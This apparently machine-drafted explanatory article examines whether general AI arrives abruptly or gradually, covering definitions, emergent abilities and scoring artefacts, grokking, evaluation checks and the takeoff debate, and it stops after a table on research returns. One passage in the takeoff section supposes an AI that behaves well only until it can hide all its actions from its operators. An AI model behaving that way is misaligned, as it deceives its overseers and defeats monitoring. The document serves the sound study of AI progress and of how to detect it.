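# Gradual or sudden arrival of general intelligence, and how to detect it: threshold tests and trend monitoring

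## What it means for general intelligence to arrive at once or by degrees

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a group of systems, that can do the range of cognitive tasks people can do. The term came into use in the early 2000s as a contrast to the "narrow" programs of the time, each of which did one job, such as reading postcodes or filtering spam. Nobody needed to say where generality began while every program fell far short of it. People who have to prepare for AGI now need to know, but they first have to ask whether it will arrive on a particular date or through a gradual accumulation of abilities.

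### Definitions, and whether they leave room for a moment of arrival

Whether general intelligence arrives at once or by degrees depends partly on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and RAND staff checked, treats AGI as a family of related concepts and lists eight. Forecast dates for these concepts can be far apart. The report cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

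Some definitions of AGI refer to its effects on the world. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, object that this describes the state of the world and not any AI system. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends in part on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients, so no laboratory test can settle the question. Under such a definition, AGI arrives over the years in which industries adopt the technology, and observers can date its arrival only in retrospect.

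Definitions based on test performance allow the arrival of AGI to be dated. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult as its standard. It divides human cognition into ten domains, following a long-established psychological theory of mental abilities, and combines test results from each into a score from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. By this definition, AGI arrives on the day a system scores 100. But the step from 99 to 100 is no bigger on this scale than the step from 56 to 57, so that date does not mark a break in the underlying progress.

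A system can meet one definition of AGI long before it meets another, because AI abilities are "jagged", far above human level at some tasks and below it at others that look easier. In a 2026 essay, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses this point to explain why the differences between definitions matter in practice, though it once seemed that a system that met one definition would soon meet the others. She compares AGI to a cloud, which has a clear position from a distance but no clear edge from inside. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result by examining a typical claim, that current systems are already AGI because they beat an educated adult at many separate tasks. Whether the claim holds depends on which family of definitions it uses.

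Microsoft and OpenAI had strong financial reasons to find a workable test for AGI, but they eventually settled on fixed dates instead. For years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows this clause through its versions. The wording in OpenAI's charter was too loose to settle a question of property. According to press reports from December 2024, the companies had agreed on a financial test: AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced terms that run to fixed calendar years, with its payments to Microsoft continuing through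 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to be the end of the clause.

### Four things that can be sudden

People who disagree about whether AGI will arrive suddenly are often talking about different events. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the usual example of a sudden technology. The first explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had reached its goal, and the consequences for the war followed quickly. The new ability, its measurement, its practical effects and the world's recognition of it came almost together. With AI, these can come years apart, and any one of them can be sudden while the others are gradual.

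A jump in the underlying ability means that one step of development produces a system that can do much more than its predecessors. This sense matters most for safety, but researchers cannot observe the ability directly and must infer it from performance on particular tasks.

A jump in a test score is evidence of a sudden gain in ability, but it can have other causes. The test questions may have leaked into the training data, or the scoring rule may give no credit until every part of an answer is right, so steady improvement shows up all at once. Conversely, a real leap in ability barely moves the score on a test that most systems already pass. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) often become saturated in this way within two years of release.

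The practical effects of a capability can arrive later than the capability itself, and at a different pace. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when society measurably changes. Productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after American factories first adopted electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly too, and conclude that no capability threshold will bring sudden economic impacts. The precedent is weaker than it looks because software needs no new wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Effects can also increase suddenly without a sudden increase in ability, for instance when a company releases a system it had kept internal, or when a system becomes reliable enough for an employer to let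 it work unsupervised.

The economic argument also has limits. Dangerous capabilities can do harm before wide deployment, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and slow economic change does not protect against that. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. They doubt it will be explosive, but allow that they could be wrong and want early warning systems for it.

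Last, people can recognise progress suddenly even when everything else about it is gradual. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek startled many analysts with a model close to the American frontier. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the shock to the analysts' failure to realise how fast capabilities spread between countries. Better monitoring would have prevented this kind of surprise. People may also not notice the arrival of AGI at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that it "kinda went whooshing by", Windows Central reported.

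### Continuous progress can be fast

Progress is continuous when capability rises through the intermediate levels, and discontinuous when it skips levels that the earlier trend would have taken a long time to cover. What counts as a long time is a matter of convention. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, measures the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of past progress that would have produced the same improvement. By that measure, computer chess had a discontinuity of a little over five years in 2007.

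The unit needs a baseline, and AI Impacts acknowledges using judgement to choose it. The choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a measure of ability stands at 10, 20 and 40 in three successive years, and the next year's system scores 160. That jump is six years of progress if the baseline is a straight line extending the latest yearly gain of 20 points. If the baseline is doubling every year, it is two years of progress, one of which was due anyway.

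Continuous progress can be slow or fast. An ability that starts at one per cent of some target and doubles at a steady pace reaches the target after about 6.6 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 100). That takes about 6.6 years if it doubles once a year, or 6.6 months if it doubles once a month. The curve is continuous and has the same shape in both cases. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, it is a straight line. On an ordinary scale, it stays near the bottom for most of its length, and about half of the total rise happens in the final doubling.

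Whether progress looks sudden depends as much on how often it is measured as on the scale used. If an ability doubles every month, an observer who tests it once a year may find it at one per cent of the target one year and far beyond it the next. Monthly tests would have shown every stage in between. The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly assessment for governments, appeared in January 2025 and needed two interim updates that year because capabilities were advancing faster than its publication cycle. Sarma and colleagues, who describe this, also count four major model releases by four companies in 25 days at the end of 2025. Coarse measurement can also hide a jump, if an analyst averages a single abrupt release into a quarter's gradual trend.

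Speed is separate again from date. A gradual transition may be close, and an abrupt one may be decades away.

### Threshold tests and trend monitoring

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, that is meant to trigger a decision or a safeguard when a system reaches it. A threshold test gives a yes-or-no result on whether a system has reached that level. The large AI developers have built their safety frameworks around thresholds for specific dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than AGI as such. Sarma and colleagues propose broader thresholds for governments. They say planners who had assumed AGI was distant should revise their assumptions if AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own or substantially automated more than half of AI research.

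Trend monitoring means measuring capability repeatedly over time. It has two purposes that are easily confused. One is to extrapolate, by fitting a line to past results and estimating when it will reach a threshold. The other is to detect whether capability has begun to grow faster or slower than before. Looking for such a change tests the assumption behind extrapolation, that the old rate will continue.

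An invented example shows how the methods differ. A collection of tests gives a score of 60, which has been rising by 10 points a year, and the threshold is 90. Extrapolation predicts that the score will reach 90 in three years. After one year, at a score of 70, the rate doubles to 20 points a year, so the score reaches 90 at the end of the second year instead of the third. The threshold test, run every six months, gives "no" at 60, 65, 70 and 80 and then "yes" at 90. Each result is correct, but none shows in advance when the score will reach the threshold. The extrapolated forecast stays a year too late until somebody revises the rate. An analyst who watches the rate can see at the reading of 80 that the score rose by 10 points in the last half-year, compared with 5 in earlier ones, which leaves six months to act.

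Scores are noisy, so one large gain could be an accident. It could also be a single jump after which growth returns to its old pace. Only a lasting rise in the rate of growth counts as acceleration, and identifying one takes more than one measurement. Watching the rate cannot establish whether AGI has arrived, even in principle, but it does not require anybody to agree on what AGI is. Sarma and colleagues ask for monitoring that can "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends".

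### General intelligence without a general system

The tests discussed so far each examine a single system. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) question the assumption that general intelligence will first appear in one system. Under their "patchwork AGI hypothesis", it may first appear in a group of AI agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. An agent here is an AI program that can take actions such as searching the web or running code.

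Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group of agents producing a financial report. One agent receives the request and divides it up. A second finds the news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the documents, and a fourth runs code to analyse the trend. The coordinating agent then writes the summary. Together they can produce an analysis that none could have produced alone. Financial analysis is only one skill, but the hypothesis is that enough combinations of this kind, over a wide enough range of tasks, would amount to general intelligence. The group may also include people. If the agents set the objectives and hire human experts only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count the result as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

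The hypothesis is wrong as a forecast if a single system becomes general before a group of agents does. Tomašev and colleagues argue that this may not happen, because a frontier model is too expensive for most tasks and businesses will prefer cheap specialists and ways of routing work among them. This is a stronger reason to expect many specialised agents than to expect them to reach generality before the best single model, since developers can keep improving that model while most customers buy something cheaper. The problem of recognising general intelligence remains whichever comes first, because groups of agents may have abilities that their members lack.

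Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge a precedent for this idea in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which proposed that advanced AI would take the form of "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks, some of which develop new services on demand. Drexler pictures all possible tasks as a space, each service as a tile covering part of it, and the gaps as services nobody has developed yet. On this view, a collection that can keep filling its gaps is general intelligence, even without a unitary agent. In slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that "comprehensive" fills the role that "general" has in AGI. Drexler describes coverage as approaching completeness tile by tile, and no single tile turns the collection into a general intelligence, so there may be no particular date when it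 arrives. Drexler saw this mainly as a safer way to obtain the benefits of AGI, while Tomašev and colleagues worry about a version that nobody designed, forming among agents with different owners.

Standardised evaluations could identify a single AGI, they write, whereas a patchwork AGI "may lack a clear moment of arrival" and may go unrecognised at first. Testing its agents one at a time would not help, because each test would correctly find that the agent is not generally intelligent. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which takes up the hypothesis, describes a collective whose members each pass their own audit, while none of the audits detects the general capability of the whole.

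Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether the change would be gradual or sudden. They suggest that if it is continuous, monitoring "collective capability growth rates" may need to supplement threshold tests. They appear to mean measuring how fast capability grows, not just forecasting its level. Their criteria for recognising a patchwork AGI still include a threshold, since the group must solve tasks beyond its members across enough domains to meet a standard of general intelligence, but they do not say where that standard lies.

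## Telling a real jump in a model's ability from an effect of the scoring

Since 2022, researchers working mostly with language models have argued about how to tell a sudden gain in ability from a gradual one that all-or-nothing scoring makes look sudden. The early papers disagreed about how many of the reported jumps were real. Later experiments found some jumps that remain under better scoring, and a few ways to predict a jump.

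### Emergent abilities and the "mirage" reply

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of a text, and larger models do this with steadily smaller errors. Their performance on particular tasks seemed to improve much less steadily. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in which small models did no better than guessing while larger ones did far better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

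OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), when their scores rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar rise at 68 billion. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its full 175 billion parameters, and its developers thought the architecture might be to blame. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and no major change in architecture. Such cases worried people who test for dangerous abilities, because one model's failure was poor evidence about what a larger model would do.

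Wei and colleagues already suspected that exact-match scoring, which gives no partial credit, contributed to the jumps. On six of the tasks, they found that small models assigned increasing probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly wrong.

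Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that scoring accounted for many of the reported jumps in ability. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are short pieces of text. If each token has a probability *p* of being right and errors are independent, the probability that a whole answer of *L* tokens is right is *p* to the power *L*, which can rise sharply while *p* rises slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by counting how many tokens they would have to change, add or remove to correct each one, and the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the original rule, which required the whole answer to be right, but used more test problems, even the smallest models beat chance.

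Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the jumps reported for BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92 per cent of those jumps appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. For LaMDA, the multiple-choice jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between a model's probabilities and the truth. The researchers also created a jump deliberately. They trained image-processing networks whose errors shrank smoothly with size, and a sudden "ability" appeared when they counted an image as correct only if its error was below a cut-off. They claimed that some of the published jumps were products of the analysis, but did not rule out real ones.

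### The arithmetic of long tasks

The same calculation applies to any task with many steps. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent. A model with accuracy *p* at each step completes the task with probability *p* to the power 20.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 | 1% |
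| 0.90 | 18 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 19.8 | 82% |

Raising the accuracy from 0.80 to 0.90 adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of completing the task, while the much smaller increase from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 46. Across the whole table, the average number of correct steps rises by less than a quarter, but the completion rate rises about seventyfold.

Real mistakes are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge for tokens, and this can greatly change the result. Suppose a model has an average accuracy of 0.90 per step, with no mistakes on half of the tasks and an accuracy of 0.80 on the rest. It completes about 51 per cent of the tasks, compared with the 12 per cent in the table. A model that corrects its own mistakes will also complete more tasks than the formula predicts. Accuracy per step is therefore useful for forecasting, but it cannot replace a measurement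 of how often the model completes the whole task.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects that people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A customer who needs a working program gets little from one in which 19 of 20 steps are right. If the completion rate rises from 12 to 82 per cent, the jump in usefulness is real, and so is the jump in danger if the task is a cyberattack. The paper adds that researchers tend to find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump, which makes it less useful as a warning. This second objection is weaker for tasks that divide naturally into steps, because an evaluator can decide beforehand to track them, and stronger for tasks such as writing code that must pass a set of tests, where the DeepMind researchers see no straightforward alternative to the pass rate.

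The same researchers searched the literature for the most worrying kind of jump, from chance to above 90 per cent in a single step of scaling. They found only a few examples, including GPT-3 on mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on a task chosen to mislead language models. In both cases, the newer model used roughly ten or more times the training compute of its predecessor, so nobody had observed performance at the levels of compute in between.

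### Jumps that remain under better scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same text. They compared the models by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text, instead of by size. On eight of their 12 sets of test questions, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. This threshold was about the same for models of different sizes. The four sets were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), a similar set in Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

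Du and colleagues then rescored the two sets of exam questions. The probability that the models gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold. The Brier score (lower is better) improved earlier, but this had little to do with knowledge. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75, and one that is confident in wrong options scores worse, so a model can improve its score just by becoming less overconfident. None of the models got below 0.75 before the threshold. LaMDA's smooth Brier scores could also have come partly from falling overconfidence, which weakens the argument based on them.

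Du and colleagues found a point at which improvement begins, and scores rose gradually after it. Their loss figure of 2.2 can't be used directly to monitor other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the developer divides it into tokens.

In grokking, a more abrupt case, a network first memorises its training examples and then, after a long period without visible progress, suddenly starts to solve examples it has never seen. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got these right but failed on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them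 rose to nearly 100 per cent. Scoring does not explain this jump, because the network's loss on the unseen pairs, a continuous measure, also fell suddenly.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network added numbers. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and added by rotation, using waves of five frequencies. This gave them two ways to look for the method earlier in training. "Restricted loss" measures how well the network performs if it can use only those five frequencies. "Excluded loss" measures how much worse it does on the training data without them.

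For the first 1,400 passes the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose, which means the rotation method was forming, although ordinary scores on both the training data and the unseen pairs barely changed. After that, the network lost what it had memorised, and its errors on unseen pairs fell sharply. The mechanism behind this sudden change in behaviour had therefore been developing for thousands of passes.

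A measure like this would be an excellent early warning if researchers could build it in time. Nanda and colleagues had to analyse the finished network first, and they say they had no way to predict when the change would come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this field, reports that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages.

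### Luck in training

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, because training is expensive. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead repeated the training at least 200 times at each size, changing only the random seed, which sets the model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one task, small transformers had to add numbers longer than any they had trained on. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share that succeeded rose with model size, mostly gradually. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure of error.

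Suppose that a training run has a 20 per cent chance of producing the ability at the smallest of four model sizes, and a 40, 60 and 80 per cent chance at the next three. A laboratory that trains one model at each size, as is usual, has a 20 per cent chance of first seeing the ability at the smallest size, 32 per cent at the second, 29 per cent at the third and 15 per cent at the largest. It may report a sharp threshold at any of these sizes, although the underlying chance rises evenly.

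Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They randomly reset the models' final layers and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5 per cent MMLU questions, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With 10 per cent, some runs still scored near zero, while others matched or beat random guessing. Above 20 per cent, all runs matched or beat guessing. It would therefore be wrong to treat this jump as a sudden gain in knowledge, because a large part of it came from learning the format.

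In the addition task, no run succeeded below a certain model size, and successes appeared abruptly once models reached it, so chance does not explain everything. Most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so a study with a single run at each size would probably have put the threshold too high.

Models can also learn abruptly within a single training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines Pythia, a family of small models with published checkpoints (copies saved throughout training), using ten seeds for each of five sizes. In simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next, at a different time for each seed. Larger models jumped earlier on average. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000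 steps apart in a run of 143,000 steps, so these changes took less than one per cent of the run.

The jumps coincided with changes in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a model draws on. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, which gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability. This is better evidence of a real change in the model than the shape of a curve. However, the models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the main results used one prompt per task.

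A model can learn individual skills abruptly while its broad ability grows smoothly. If it learns many skills at different times, its average score across them rises steadily. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a study that predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the compute. A sudden gain in general ability would require a model to learn many skills at once, perhaps because they all depended on the same missing component.

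### Predicting a jump before it appears

One method is to make an ability appear early. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that extra training on a task brings out the ability in weaker models than would otherwise have it, and that the amount of extra training data affects how much weaker they can be. By varying that amount, researchers can estimate when the ability will appear in models without the extra training. The experiments used exam questions and school mathematics, with models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. To use the method on a dangerous ability, a developer would have to train a model in that ability, which requires additional precautions.

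Another approach is to look inside the model for a component that the ability depends on. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, and tracked when each acquired induction, the ability to continue a pattern by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. The known precursor is a part of the network that attends to the previous token. The models formed this part in almost the same order as they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning time was 975 training steps, about 15 per cent of the run.

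Howe then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons, ten models formed the precursor even though the experiment blocked them from acquiring induction. The simple warning sign gave a false alarm for all ten, while a stricter sign, which required a combination of the mechanism's parts, gave none. Howe's results are better than those of Nanda and colleagues because the forecasts came before the event. But such forecasts depend on knowing which ability to expect and how a network implements it, and nobody knows this for most of the abilities that would make up general intelligence.

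### How to check an apparent jump

An evaluator should first make sure that only the model has changed. A new harness, the software that gives a model its memory, tools and way of working, can cause a jump in scores by itself.

The easiest check is to rescore the model's existing answers with partial credit, for example by counting correct steps. If the developer shares the model's probabilities, the evaluator can also track the probability of the right answer. If the jump disappears, the ability grew gradually, even if it became useful suddenly. If the jump remains, the scoring rule is a less likely cause, especially when several continuous measures change together, as *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found with word length and vocabulary. Each new score needs its own baseline for guessing because of the problem Du and colleagues found with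 the Brier score.

The evaluator should also ask the same questions in more than one format. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model became competent at completing statements of fact after 70,000 training steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at negated multiple-choice questions only after 868,000. If the model had been tested in one format, the date of the apparent jump would have depended as much on the format as on the model's knowledge. It also helps to score easy and hard questions separately, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that combining them can create an apparent threshold.

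The next check is to test models of intermediate ability. In the 20-step example, an evaluator who tests only the models with accuracies of 0.80 and 0.99 sees the completion rate jump from 1 to 82 per cent, but adding two models between them is enough to show a curve. These can be checkpoints from the training run or models of intermediate size. Outside evaluators usually have to ask the developer for them. A developer that reports a surprising jump without testing its own checkpoints has left out an obvious check.

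Repeating the training with different random seeds shows whether the timing of a jump was luck. This is impractical for the largest models, but a developer can repeat the training of small ones, or reset a few layers of an existing model and train it further, as Zhao and colleagues did. The developer should report the share of runs that succeed, because an average can mislead. If half of the runs score 0 and half score 100, the average of 50 describes none of them. Running the same finished model several times is also worthwhile, but it measures only the variation in that model's answers, not the effect of luck in its training.

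Testing a model on more tasks makes low success rates easier to detect. A model with a true success rate of 1.15 per cent, which corresponds to an accuracy of 0.80 on each of 20 steps, has a 56 per cent chance of failing every task in a set of 50. With 400 tasks, that chance falls to 1 per cent. A model that fails all 50 tasks could still have a true success rate of almost 6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A score of zero on a small test is therefore weak evidence that a later gain in ability was sudden.

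The last check is whether the model trained on the test. *BAITBENCH* (2026) lists several ways this happens. Training and test examples may come from the same source, a test question may have a near-duplicate in the training data, or developers may try version after version of a model on the same test and keep whatever raises the score. Searching for identical text misses paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Evaluators without access to the training data can write new problems of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the jump recurs.

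A newer model may score higher because it has had more practice at the type of task being tested, as the Qwen2.5 models had when the share of MMLU questions in their training went up. Testing on new problems will not detect this, but a developer can check for it by giving the older and newer models the same additional training on the task and comparing them again. If the gap closes, the jump came mostly from practice and is weak evidence of a wider gain in ability.

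## Arguments and historical evidence on how abrupt the transition will be

A model can learn individual skills abruptly while its average score rises smoothly, so experiments on individual skills do not show how abruptly general intelligence will arrive. Before looking at any measurements, people monitoring AI progress can draw on a long debate about how intelligence grows, the record of earlier technologies, and models of what happens when AI does AI research.

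### The case for a sudden transition

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently advanced machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, until machines far surpassed human intelligence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, framed this in terms of returns on investment, asking how much more intelligence a machine gains by using what it already has to improve itself. If each gain leads to a larger one, improvement keeps accelerating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a similar idea in his 2014 book on superintelligence, where he defined the speed of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. Once the system supplies most of the effort itself, every improvement adds to that effort. Bostrom thought the step from human level to far beyond it could then take as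 little as hours or days.

Yudkowsky's main historical example is human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain design, and natural selection could have added only a modest number of genes since their ancestors separated. Yet humans learned metallurgy and nuclear physics, which evolution had not prepared them for. He concludes that a small change in design can open up many fields at once. He also takes the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved.

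He also argues that gradual technological progress can have abrupt effects. An hour before the first nuclear reactor started its chain reaction, the pile of uranium and graphite was almost ready but produced nothing useful. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of its actions from its operators has a reason to behave well, but it may lose that reason once it is sure it can hide all of them. A monitor would then see a sudden change in behaviour without any jump in the capability curve.

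### The case for continuous but fast progress

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued instead for a gradual transition in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that already has large effects. Many developers compete to make AI useful and adopt improvements as they find them, so its usefulness should rise without large jumps.

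The gradual transition Christiano predicted would still be fast. World output was doubling about every 25 years, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected a four-year period in which it doubles before the first one-year period in which it does. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. A later model by the researcher Tom Davidson also describes a continuous transition. As Astral Codex Ten summarises it, AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

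Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build technology. Traits that nobody is trying to improve often change suddenly, whereas AI developers work on usefulness directly. Yudkowsky replies that a precursor can contain 95 per cent of the ideas in a later system and have much less than 10 per cent of its effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, used mostly existing techniques and still broke the earlier trend in computer Go.

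Neither argument is conclusive. Christiano gives a good reason to doubt that AI will follow the path of evolution, but AI design could still contain a comparable step. Yudkowsky shows that such a step has happened once, though developers may already have useful systems before they reach one.

Economic growth is a poor way to tell in time whether the transition will be gradual or sudden. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output growing at its usual rate until very late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that output could also surge late if AI progress is gradual, because AI starts as a small part of the economy. Suppose AI produces 1 per cent of output and grows tenfold each year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent. Total output then grows by 12 per cent in the first year and 83 per cent in the second, although neither part's growth rate has changed.

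In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a nearer event on which they disagreed, and chose whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. According to *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8 per cent and Yudkowsky at 16 per cent or more. Models from Google and OpenAI reached the gold standard in 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, since both thought it unlikely. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Crossing the gold-medal threshold was therefore weak evidence of a jump in mathematical ability.

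### Jumps in earlier technologies

The two sides also disagree about how often technologies jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015–2020) examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as ship size, explosives and building height. The researchers extended each trend and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record came. They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything longer large. They also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from the earlier trend.

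They found 88 jumps that were at least ten years ahead of trend, spread over 20 of the trends. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 of the large jumps were also robust. Ten events produced all 14. (Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counts 37 trends and the same ten events.) The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. On average, about 1.4 per cent of new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps.

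These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends they expected to contain jumps. They call the result a loose upper bound, though they may also have missed some jumps in trends they followed only briefly.

Jumps of at least ten years' progress appeared in 13 of 16 trends in single product features, such as ship size, but in only two of six trends in how well a product did its main job. Neither of those two trends had a large jump. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern because they brought no clear early gain in explosive power per dollar. Six trends are too few to establish a rule, but the difference supports Christiano's view that people make steadier progress on what they are trying to improve. It also gives monitors reason to expect more jumps in a single narrow benchmark than in a broad measure of usefulness.

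The number of jumps found in a data series can depend on the trend it is compared with. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven jumps of 10 to 100 years' progress between 1637 and 1876 if the expected trend is linear or exponential. If the expected trend is a hyperbola, a curve whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, none of those jumps exceeds ten years. A monitor who assumes a constant growth rate may therefore mistake steady acceleration for a series of jumps.

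Looking only for jumps can miss a change in the rate of progress. No land speed record came more than ten years ahead of a linear trend, but around the time of the first jet-propelled car, the records' rate of increase went from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Superconductors had both a large jump and a faster trend. A material discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend, and afterwards the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41.

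Neither of the study's two AI cases had a jump equal to ten years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, did not qualify, although it could be compared with only two earlier years of contest results. The ratings of the best chess programs contained no such jump between 1984 and 2018. But a ten-year cut-off is badly suited to AI. If a capability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A jump of one or two years' progress could overwhelm a developer's safeguards, and the study provides little evidence on how common those jumps are.

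### How a smooth process can hide a sharp condition

Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that each side of the debate write down the return-on-investment curve it assumes, so that historical evidence could count against it. Researchers now do this with a quantity called the returns to research effort, *r*.

Suppose AI does all AI research and computing power is fixed. Software quality grows as cumulative research effort to the power *r*. Better software lets the same computers run proportionally more automated researchers, who produce more research. Each doubling of software quality then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

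| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 16.2 months | 14.5 years | 53 years |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 12.4 months | 16.7 months | 11.8 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.05 | 0.97 | 11.6 months | 8.9 months | 8.7 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 9.5 months | 1.5 months | 4.4 years |

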